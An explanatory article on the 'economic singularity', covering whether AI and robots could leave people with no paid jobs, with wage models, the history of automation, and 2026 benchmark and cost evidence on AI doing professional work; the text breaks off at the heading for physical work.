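# The economic singularity: whether advanced AI could leave humans with no paid jobs, and how the transition might go

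## What the economic singularity means

The economic singularity is a hypothetical point in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at which machines can do every task a human might do for money, and do it cheaper, better and faster. If employers then chose the machine every time, nobody could earn a living from a job. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether and when machines will get that far, and about whether jobs would disappear if they did.

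The term in this sense comes from Calum Chace, a British writer on AI, who says he coined it about a decade earlier (Chace, 2025). ADP's *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018) quotes his book *Surviving AI* as describing a moment when AI makes "most of us unemployed, and indeed unemployable". In physics, a singularity lies behind an event horizon, past which an observer can see nothing. In *Two Singularities*, a blog post about the book, Chace (2015) argued that the loss of jobs deserves the same word. He doubted that capitalism and liberal democracy would keep working after full automation and found it very hard to see what could replace them.

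Chace has used the term for both mass joblessness and a level of machine ability. In 2025 he described the moment when "the vast majority of humans" have no jobs left to do. Chace (2016), in *The Economic Singularity*, a post presenting his book of that name, predicted machines able to do anything "that we can do for money cheaper, faster and better". Such machines would not guarantee mass joblessness, because there might be too few of them to do all the work, or customers might insist on a human being. The term is clearer if it refers only to what machines can do, with joblessness treated as a possible consequence that needs its own argument.

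### Taking the definition apart

The phrase "every task" makes the definition very demanding. Most jobs involve several tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, writes up notes, calms a frightened patient and helps him out of bed. Software that wrote perfect notes would still leave the nurse the other three. The definition also covers physical work, because Chace counts robots along with AI systems, and tasks that nobody has invented yet, because people might one day do them for money. One task that machines cannot do is enough to postpone the singularity. Chace also says that as long as some paid work remains that only people can do, nearly everyone will have a job. That does not follow from the definition, because the remaining work might require a skill that few displaced workers have, such as singing opera.

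The phrase "for money" excludes unpaid activities such as cooking the family dinner or playing football in the park, which people could go on doing however good the machines became. Whether a machine can do a paid task also depends on what the buyer is paying for. Spectators at a sprint final pay to watch humans race, even though a motorbike would cover the hundred metres faster. Where the human is part of the product, it is doubtful that any machine can do the task at all.

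"Cheaper, better and faster" is three separate tests, and a machine can pass two and fail the third. A robot might fold laundry perfectly in half the time a person takes, but cost five times as much per shirt. A translation program might be instant and nearly free, but garble a contract. A delivery robot might be cheap and careful, but so slow that the soup arrives cold. Few buyers insist on all three, though. Many would accept a slightly worse translation at a hundredth of the price, so machines could take over much paid work before the economic singularity in the strict sense.

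"Cheaper" is the hardest of the three to pin down, because wages can change. A worker competing with a cheap machine can offer to work for less. A numerical example of a small economy helps show what happens then.

### An economy made of bakeries

In a hypothetical economy, identical bakeries pay their workers in loaves. Each bakery has a fixed set of ovens and ten equally good workers. Because the ovens get crowded, each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. The first adds 20 loaves a day, the next 19, and so on down to the tenth, who adds 11. Together they bake 155 loaves a day.

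If any one of the ten left, the bakery would lose 11 loaves, so the owner will not pay anyone more than that. Competition from other bakeries stops the wage from settling much lower. In general, a wage tends towards the value of the last hour worked, which can be far below the average value of an hour. The ten workers together take home 110 loaves, or 71 per cent of output, which is the labour share. The owner's 45 loaves, the other 29 per cent, are the capital share.

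If the bakery then gets better ovens that raise every worker's contribution by half, the tenth worker adds 16.5 loaves and the wage rises to match. This is augmentation, in which a machine helps a person do a task.

Automation means the machine does the task alone. Suppose that, with the old ovens, the owner can hire any number of robots that do everything a baker does, for 5 loaves a day each. He stops at six because a seventh would cost more than it added. Output rises to 200 loaves, but no human can now earn more than 5, since a robot would do the same work for that. Labour's share of output drops to 25 per cent. After paying 30 loaves for the robots and 50 in wages, the owner keeps 120.

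All ten people can still have jobs in this bakery if they accept less than half their old pay. The robot was much cheaper than a worker paid 11 loaves, but it is no cheaper than one paid 5. So a cheaper machine leaves people without paid work only if it costs less than the lowest pay a person could live on or would accept. The wage also depends on the supply of machines. If only three robots were available, it would settle at 8 loaves instead of 5.

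These robots are perfect substitutes for bakers. Most real machines replace people in some tasks and need them in others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage rise in firms' ratio of machine hours to human hours when the price of a machine hour falls by 1 per cent relative to wages. Suppose a firm starts with one machine hour for every human hour and spends the same on each, and the relative price of a machine hour then halves.

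| Elasticity of substitution | Machine hours per human hour afterwards | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 33% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 1, the two are complements, and people's scarce time earns a larger share of income as machines get cheaper; above 1, the machines' share grows instead. The demand for computing has a similar threshold. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) observes that for decades people have bought more computing in almost exact proportion to the fall in its price, so information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. AI would take over the economy only if demand rose more than proportionally as prices fell.

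### Four things "no paid jobs" can mean

At the extreme, employers would hire nobody at any wage. This could happen because employing someone has costs besides pay. Suppose a worker would add 5 loaves a day to a bakery's output, but the extra floor space, insurance and mistakes would cost the bakery the equivalent of 6. The bakery would lose a loaf a day even if the worker were unpaid.

In a less extreme case, employers still hire, but only below a subsistence wage, which is the pay needed to buy food, shelter and other necessities. Suppose those necessities cost 7 loaves a day, but competition from the robots keeps the wage at 5. People with savings, a pension or a state income might still take the job for the extra loaves. Employment could then remain fairly high even though no one could live on wages alone.

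Or jobs might survive for a small minority. Chace worried in 2015 about a society in which a few people own most of the wealth and "are the only ones actively engaged in any kind of economic activity". His 2016 book was milder. In a review, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Chace as asking whether automation will leave "a large minority of people – perhaps a majority" without paid work. Strictly speaking, if the minority's jobs survive in an open market, there must still be some task that machines cannot do on better terms, so the economic singularity has not arrived. People without jobs would find the difference hard to notice. Average earnings would also hide the loss of jobs. If five people in a hundred earned forty times the old wage and the rest earned nothing, average earnings per head would have doubled.

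Finally, jobs might exist only because of a subsidy or a law. A government could pay each bakery to keep its human staff, or require a human signature on every batch of bread. Everybody might then have a job even though machines could do all the work. A paid job in the ordinary sense is work that someone buys at a market wage without a subsidy, so a subsidised job doesn't count, though it may still be useful to the person who holds it. A job protected by law does pay a wage, but customers cover that wage in the price of the bread, and the job lasts as long as the law does.

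### What the economic singularity is not

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) used the same phrase in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in September 2015, the month of Chace's blog post. He meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth driven by computing, for which "growth singularity" is a better name. He set the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year and judged that it was not near.

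One of his simulations shows how much the two ideas differ. In it, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is extremely fast and nearly all income goes to capital. Yet workers become very rich, because wages also soar and are growing at 200 per cent a year by year 80. The model assumes that everyone has work, so its results are not evidence that they would. Machines could also replace workers without causing explosive growth. If machines did every task for 3 per cent less than people, firms would have a reason to switch, but goods would be only about 3 per cent cheaper, and that alone would not bring growth close to 20 per cent a year.

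The technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, AI far beyond human intellect, with changes too fast and too large for people to follow. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, meant this kind in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*. He told the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change, and wrote that the world is in the early stages of the singularity. He was persuaded by AI working at the frontier of science, which can happen while roofers and nurses are as busy as ever. Conversely, machines no smarter than a competent employee could undercut people at every job without superintelligence. Chace expects the economic singularity to come first, by a few years, reasoning that "there is more to life than jobs".

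Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI able to do every task, or every economically valuable task, that humans can do. This definition leaves out price, and an AGI that cost $500 an hour to run would put few cleaners out of work. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues more broadly in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economic singularity also does not require AGI, since thousands of machines, each good at one task, would be enough.

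Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work that people did for pay, and it can affect one trade at a time. A typist who loses her job to word processing and never finds another is technologically unemployed, even if there is plenty of work for other people. The economic singularity could also happen without technological unemployment, if the law kept everyone in a job or if workers accepted wages as low as the cost of using a robot, as the bakers did.

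Recessions also put people out of work, but the cause is a fall in spending, which leaves employers needing fewer staff. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished this kind of unemployment from the technological kind, as Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost*. When spending recovers, the jobs normally come back, but after an economic singularity the extra spending could buy more work from machines instead. Output also need not fall as it does in a recession, since the bakery with robots bakes more bread than before.

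Other writers use the phrase more loosely. Zhou (2026), in *The Economic Singularity*, reports that the political scientist Steven Hill applied it to the harm the gig economy does to American workers, and that the Chinese economist Cai Fang uses it to mean an employment shock that good policy can avoid.

### Older versions of the idea

The English economist David Ricardo at first thought that machinery would benefit every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that he had been wrong and that substituting machines for labour is "often very injurious" to labourers. A century later, Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) popularised the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought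 that living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, and that people might share the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. He expected these changes to come gradually. The American economist Robert Heilbroner was gloomier in the 1960s, warning that machines were making human labour itself redundant (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, 2013).

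Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, came closest to Chace's premise when he wrote in 1965 that computers would become able, within his own era, to do "anything a man can do". But in a 1960 essay, quoted by Langlois (2002) in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, he expected people to keep an edge in flexible problem-solving, in using their eyes and hands, and in walking over rough ground. Trammell and Korinek (2021), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, therefore overstate his view when they credit him with predicting in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes a result from Simon's 1965 book that average wages should rise if capital gets cheaper relative to consumer goods. In the bakeries, the ovens instead became more expensive, and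 the owner's income from them rose from 45 loaves to 120. When Heilbroner attacked the book, Simon (1966) replied that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. Chace shares Simon's forecast about machines but not his confidence about jobs. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, expected AI to do away with most toil and thought people should welcome it.

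## The argument, and the reply that new jobs always appear

Chace argues that the economic singularity will come unless people stop improving machines, which he thinks they have too much incentive to continue, or unless machines hit a "silicon ceiling". Spelling out the steps he leaves implicit gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines keep getting better at the tasks people do for pay.
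2. No ceiling stops them short of human ability.
3. At each task, a machine eventually costs less than a person.
4. When new kinds of work appear, machines do that work too.
5. Employers therefore stop hiring people.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical claims about technology. Chace says machines are improving at a "faster-than-exponential rate", because better algorithms add to the gains from faster chips, while people barely improve. But exponential progress can be fast or slow. Suppose a machine is a thousandth as good as a person at some task. If its ability doubles every year, it catches up in about ten years, but if it doubles every twenty years, catching up takes about two centuries.

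Premise 3 is partly economic, since it depends on wages as well as engineering. The conclusion is also economic, and it fails if people can still earn a living by accepting lower pay or by doing the tasks where machines' advantage over them is smallest. Economists have usually attacked premise 4, arguing that new jobs have always replaced the old ones.

### The lump of labour

In 1891 the British economist David Schloss gave the name "theory of the Lump of Labour" to the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so the more one person does, the less remains for everyone else. Economists now call this the lump of labour fallacy. Schloss gave no explicit reason for rejecting the belief, but *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) gives the modern reason. Higher productivity makes people richer, and if their wants have no limit, they will always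 buy more.

This shows that the amount of work can grow, but not who will do it. Suppose a town pays for 1,000 hours of work a week, all done by people. Machines then take 600 of those hours, goods become cheaper, and the townspeople can afford another 1,000 hours of work. Human hours rise to 1,400 if people do all the new work, but fall to 400 if machines do it, even though the town is buying twice as much work as before. People need to do at least 600 of the new hours to keep their total at 1,000.

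Chace also writes that nothing requires the new jobs to go to humans. Autor and colleagues, labour economists who do not predict mass joblessness, agree that the standard reply is not "ironclad". Demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of income stays constant, and in the United States that share has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s. They also cite economist Daniel Susskind's scenario of "task encroachment", in which machines take over more and more tasks until the labour share approaches zero. Within a single occupation, jobs can disappear quickly. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switches city by city, and within a decade of each changeover the number of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

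### Displacement and new tasks

Two centuries of such losses have not driven the labour share anywhere near zero. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) explain why in *Automation and New Tasks* by separating three effects of technology. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose it (the displacement effect). Production also gets cheaper and expands, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). And some inventions create tasks that people do better than machines, which brings workers back into production (the reinstatement effect).

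The productivity effect does not always make up for the displacement. Suppose a firm adds $100 million of value and pays 60 per cent of it to workers. If automation cuts the share to 50 per cent, output has to grow by a fifth to keep the wage bill at $60 million. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces will not raise output that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. In their framework, a so-so technology can harm workers more than a highly productive one, because it displaces them without making anybody much richer.

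American farming shows all three effects. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. Yet demand for labour in the whole economy rose as activity moved into industry, which used more labour. Industry's labour share climbed from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890 as factories created new jobs.

For the period since the Second World War, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect changed American demand for labour per year:

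| | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks lost to machines | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks for people | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth of the wage bill per head | 2.5% | 1.33% |

New tasks almost exactly offset the lost ones in the first four decades, but offset only half the loss in the next three. The cumulative shortfall lowered labour demand by about 10 per cent, though pay per head still grew because productivity rose.

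Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these figures from labour shares rather than counting tasks. They took the change in each industry's labour share, removed the part that wages and capital costs could explain, and treated any remaining fall as automation and any remaining rise as new tasks. If an industry both automated tasks and added new ones within five years, this method captures only the net change, so the true flows in both directions were probably larger. Other causes, such as a change in workers' bargaining power, would also show up as a change in tasks. The halving is therefore a reasonable but fairly indirect reading of the labour share data.

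### Counting new kinds of jobs

A more direct approach is to look for jobs that did not exist before. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on its forms, and adds a title when enough people report it. It added "technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues used this index in *New Frontiers* (2024) to estimate that roughly 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940.

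People often quote that figure as proof that new jobs always appear, but it is probably too high. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so if a tenth of an occupation's titles were new, researchers using this method assumed that a tenth of its workers held them. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues gained access to what individual workers had written. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–23 were in jobs introduced since 1970, compared with the one in three that the older method would have produced. In 1950, 7.2 per cent were in jobs introduced since 1930. Allowing for the longer window in the recent data, new kinds of work seem to have gained workers at roughly the same pace in both periods, although Autor and colleagues warn against reading much into the comparison.

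Automation itself does not seem to create the new jobs. Autor and colleagues compared American patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and with job titles that describe what workers produce. Patents for improving an occupation's products, such as a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails, predicted new job titles. Patents for automating workers' tasks, such as a 1976 mail-processing machine, did not, and they reduced employment in the occupations affected. So people who lose work to a machine can't count on it to create other work for them, and depend instead on other inventions or on new demand from customers.

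### Would machines take the new work as well?

This research can't show what fraction of new tasks have gone to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model that people have the advantage in the newest tasks. In a footnote, they set aside new tasks that suit machines better, such as automated detection. Autor and colleagues think it plausible that automation creates new tasks for machines, but they could not measure them. The census misses tasks that machines have done from the start, because those tasks never become anyone's job title.

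A better way to judge the premise is to ask why people got so much of the new work. This was probably because people could learn an unfamiliar task, while engineers had to design a machine for it, which was seldom worthwhile until the task was common and well understood. The pay data fit this explanation. Autor and colleagues found that workers in jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned about 5 per cent more than similar workers in long-established jobs. The premium was under 2 per cent for jobs from 1980–2000 and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. They think new work pays well because few people yet have the expertise, and that the advantage fades as more people acquire it.

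AI could shorten that period drastically. A person may need years of training to do a new job, but once one copy of an AI system can do a task, every other copy can too. Suppose that 100 new kinds of job appear each year and each employs 10,000 people until machines take it over. If that takes 40 years, such jobs employ 40 million people at any time, but if it takes two years, they employ only 2 million. New jobs appear equally often in both cases, so it could remain true that new jobs always appear even if most people could no longer find work.

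Machines that met the strict definition of the economic singularity could do new tasks too, so premise 4 would hold automatically. The historical record cannot refute that, but it does show that machines have so far lacked this generality, and that new work is a source of jobs as long as they lack it.

### What happened to the horses

Chace accepts that economists are mostly right about the past, but says automation did cause lasting unemployment for horses. He writes that 22 million horses were working in the United States in 1915, "pulling vehicles", and that the country has two million today. The Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in 1983, when he predicted that the role of humans in production would diminish as the horse's had.

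Chace's first number is close to the count of horses on farms, which peaked at 21.4 million in 1915 according to *1938* (2013), a blog post of old farm statistics. Most of these horses would have pulled ploughs and other farm machinery, and some were too young to work. The figure also leaves out mules and the horses in towns and mines. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that the farm total including mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and that the number of these animals old enough to work peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. Chace's figure of two million for today is too low, since the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) gives 6.65 million. But Olmstead and Rhode note that by 1999 people kept almost all American horses for recreation, so Chace is right that the work has gone.

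The number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even though railways had replaced the stagecoach, according to a passage by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Anyone reasoning from that record in 1900 would have wrongly concluded that new work for horses always appears.

The tractor then took over horses' tasks one at a time. Early models could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could do this went on sale in 1924, and rubber tyres, fitted from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. Many farms kept both horses and tractors for years, but by the early 1940s most no longer needed horses. Meanwhile, the price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, after inflation, and feed got cheaper too. This helped horses compete for a while, much as a worker can by accepting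 lower pay.

Falling prices did not keep horses in work, because a horse still ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year and a colt took years to raise. Breeders cut back as prices fell relative to the cost of rearing, and by the mid-1920s the main breeding states typically had less than a third as many registered studs as a decade earlier. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, counted almost 26 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958. Horses became unemployable when their work was worth less than their keep, and the equivalent for people is a market wage below subsistence.

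The most obvious difference between people and horses is that people can do more kinds of work. Tractors displaced farm workers as well as horses, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million workers. Farmhands could take jobs in factories or offices, whereas horses could do little except pull. This versatility is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy, but it protects people only as long as they can do things that machines cannot, which will not last if premises 2 and 3 are true.

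The other differences have more to do with income than with employment. People, unlike horses, can own the machines and live on the profits. They can also vote for policies that spare them the horse's fate, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue in an article discussed in Afflictor's *It's Not Unreasonable To Expect People To Vote For Policies That Will*. Such policies might protect jobs by law, but they might instead tax the owners of machines and pay everybody else. People are also customers, and some will prefer to buy from other people, but needing buyers does not oblige businesses to hire anyone. Chace's 2016 book predicted that an economy with mass unemployment would contract for lack of demand. Hanson replied in his review that markets "can do just fine" if average spending grows, even when the typical person spends less.

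### Is this time different?

Hanson's more basic complaint was that the book relied mainly on impressive demonstrations as evidence. People had cited such demonstrations in every previous automation boom to argue that "this time is different". Chace had based his case on the claims that machines could in principle do the tasks in our jobs, were approaching or overtaking people at handling images and language, and were improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all three claims might have been true for centuries and might remain true for centuries more before most jobs disappeared. Exponential progress is compatible with a steady rate of job loss. For instance, if every doubling of computing power lets machines do another 1 per cent of jobs, regular doublings remove jobs at a constant pace.

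Hanson also offered to bet Chace $5,000 to $100 that AI would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. That decade has passed, but "full human level" is vague enough that people could dispute who would have won.

His objection is a good reason to distrust demonstrations, since a machine that performs a task once on stage may be too expensive or unreliable to use. It applies less to machines already in use. By 2025 Chace could cite driving, warehouse work, translation and simple marketing copy as jobs that machines did without people in some settings.

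Chace's other reply is that most past automation was mechanisation, which replaced muscle, whereas AI replaces thinking. Brynjolfsson and McAfee draw the same contrast in Reason's *Will They Take Our Jobs?*. Steam power increased the demand for labour because people had to tend the machines and staff the new industries that grew up around them. A steam engine could not tend itself or keep the factory's accounts, but an AI system might be able to do the equivalent of both.

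Machines were replacing more than physical labor long before advanced AI. They replaced telephone operators, and office software has been replacing clerks for decades. People still found new work, but in different kinds of jobs. Autor and colleagues found that between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in factory and office jobs with middling pay, while since 1980 it has been mainly in well-paid professional jobs and secondarily in low-paid services. The professions became the main source of new work because earlier software could not do most of what professionals do. If AI can, people who lose office jobs will have to compete with machines for the new professional jobs as well.

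## Whether machines can do every paid task for less

By late 2026, AI systems could do much professional work, especially in software. They succeeded much more often when the task was clearly defined and the result was easy to check. Robots were further behind. This evidence bears on the first three premises of Chace's argument: that machines keep improving, that their improvement has no limit, and that they eventually cost less than people.

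### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI ability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, systems that use tools such as a code editor to work through many steps on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve for each agent that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a professional two hours, although the agent usually works several times faster.

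By May 2026 these tasks were too easy for the best agents, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. However, most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

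Later doublings in the length of task AI can complete also represent more progress than some of the earlier ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

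METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not do every job. The people it timed were new to each task, so the horizon corresponds to a day's work by a new hire rather than by someone who has spent years on a project. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Finally, a computer can score the tasks, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no clear test of success.

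The November report included some tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at such tasks too, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Progress has probably been faster in mathematics and programming because developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody will know for months whether an answer was good.

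AI companies' records of their own work show a similar divide. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that when its researchers delegate tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents complete 46 per cent of them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

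The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such records to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He estimated that the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time was about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. One objection is that some real requests are too vague or too ambitious for anybody to fulfil. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests are like this, no system can reach 80 per cent. Real work is clearly harder for AI than METR's original tasks, but the size of the gap is much less certain than Naam's multiples suggest.

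### How often AI finishes paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from the platform Upwork that freelancers have already done for money. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $632.60. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

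The best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. By July 2026, less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed on 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Developers have since released stronger models that are not yet ranked on the index.

Longer projects were no harder for the models than shorter ones. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. This may also explain part of the gap Naam found, because if success hardly depends on length, a small change in the overall success rate can move the 80 per cent point a long way.

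Other tests cover narrower kinds of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as laying out a circuit board. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 tax assignments, and an agent passes only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking scheme. The testing firm Artificial Analysis sets legal work, such as reviewing contracts before a company takeover. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested 21 programming tasks for websites built with the Rails software. The best results in the second half of 2026 were:

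| Work | Full success |
|---|---|
| Website programming | 92% |
| Professional tasks with checkable answers | 45.9% |
| Legal assignments | 20.8% |
| Freelance projects | 15.8% |
| Tax assignments | 10.8% |

The legal result shows how a model can meet nearly all the criteria and still fail most assignments. The model with 20.8 per cent full success met 94.4 per cent of the individual criteria. If an assignment had 27 separate criteria and the model had a 94.4 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 21 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would lift full success to 76 per cent. A modest improvement in each part of a job can therefore produce a sudden rise in the number of jobs that AI completes.

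A high score would still not show that AI could replace the people who do this work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained to establish that. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelancers' work. One of the other two tests was GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, but the rating, like a chess rating, only compares models with one another and doesn't measure how often they succeed.

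### What a finished task costs

An employer choosing between a machine and a person has to compare the cost of a finished task. The machine is cheaper if:

(computing + equipment + supervision + expected cost of errors) ÷ success rate < wage + overheads

The costs on the left are for one attempt. Dividing them by the success rate accounts for failures that somebody notices, since the firm pays for those attempts too. The expected cost of errors covers mistakes that nobody notices until they do damage. People also make mistakes, so the right-hand side should include the cost of theirs.

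Suppose a bookkeeper takes two hours to reconcile a small company's monthly accounts. The work costs $80, made up of $60 in wages, $15 in overheads and $5 for the expected cost of her mistakes. An AI system does the same accounts for $4 of computing, but somebody has to check them, and any error the checker misses costs $2,000 to fix. At first the system succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, and the checker misses an error in 1 per cent. Later it succeeds in 80 per cent, and the checker misses an error in 0.5 per cent.

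| | 40% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $4 | $4 |
| Equipment | $1 | $1 |
| Supervision | $15 | $15 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | $20 | $10 |
| Cost per attempt | $40 | $30 |
| **Cost per finished set of accounts** | **$100** | **$37.50** |

The bookkeeper costs $20 less than the unreliable system but over $40 more than the system in the second comparison. Even with free computing, the unreliable system would not have been cheaper than the bookkeeper. It would still have cost $90 per set, because most of the expense came from checking its work and from its mistakes.

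The formula assumes that a second attempt might work where the first failed, which is often untrue. METR found that an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks near that length and always failed at another third. The firm could instead try the AI once and give its failures to the bookkeeper. The unreliable system would then cost $40 plus 60 per cent of $80, or $88 per set, and the reliable one would cost $46. This doesn't change which option is cheaper, but the bookkeeper keeps a fifth of the work even after the AI improves.

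The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison between the cost of AI and the prices people charge. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models. If every attempt had used its full budget, Fable 5 would have cost $949 for each project that the evaluators accepted, compared with an average human price of $632.60. Claude Opus 4.8, which passed only 8.3 per cent of projects, would have cost about $600, but $5 of checking per attempt would raise that to $660. Actual spending was lower than the caps, and a client who knew which projects suited AI would pay less per accepted project than these averages. Still, on freelance work as a whole, AI was not clearly cheaper than people in mid-2026.

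Checking work is hard to automate because the checker needs many of the same skills as the worker. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent, so people had rejected at least 65 per cent of the projects it accepted. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture should have shown the project's 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and a client would have had to open the model to see that it was crude and misshapen.

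Checking an AI's legal work can cost far more than running the AI. The best legal model costs $7.33 per assignment, or about $35 per fully correct one, which is the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time. But if a lawyer charging $200 an hour spent an hour checking each assignment and threw out the failures, each fully correct one would cost nearly $1,000. In practice, she would correct the flawed drafts, which would cost less but still require a lawyer.

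Code is often easy to check because a computer can run it. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for a total of $75, or $1.29 per solution. That is less than it would cost to have a programmer read the instructions. The median attempt took 5.4 minutes.

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a larger example. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, and spent about $120,000 on AI. One engineer led most of the work with the support of a team, and estimated that it would previously have taken a whole team a year or two. If that meant five engineers for 18 months, each costing $200,000 a year, the old way would have cost $1.5 million. However, a rewrite suits AI unusually well, because the existing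 program shows exactly what the new one should do. GitHub might also never have attempted the rewrite at the old price, in which case the AI did not take anyone's work.

AI can be expensive even where it is useful. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Over 250 working days that would be $5.75 million, more than almost any employee earns. Few employers would pay that much to replace an ordinary researcher, though some might pay it to make a brilliant one more productive.

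### Physical work

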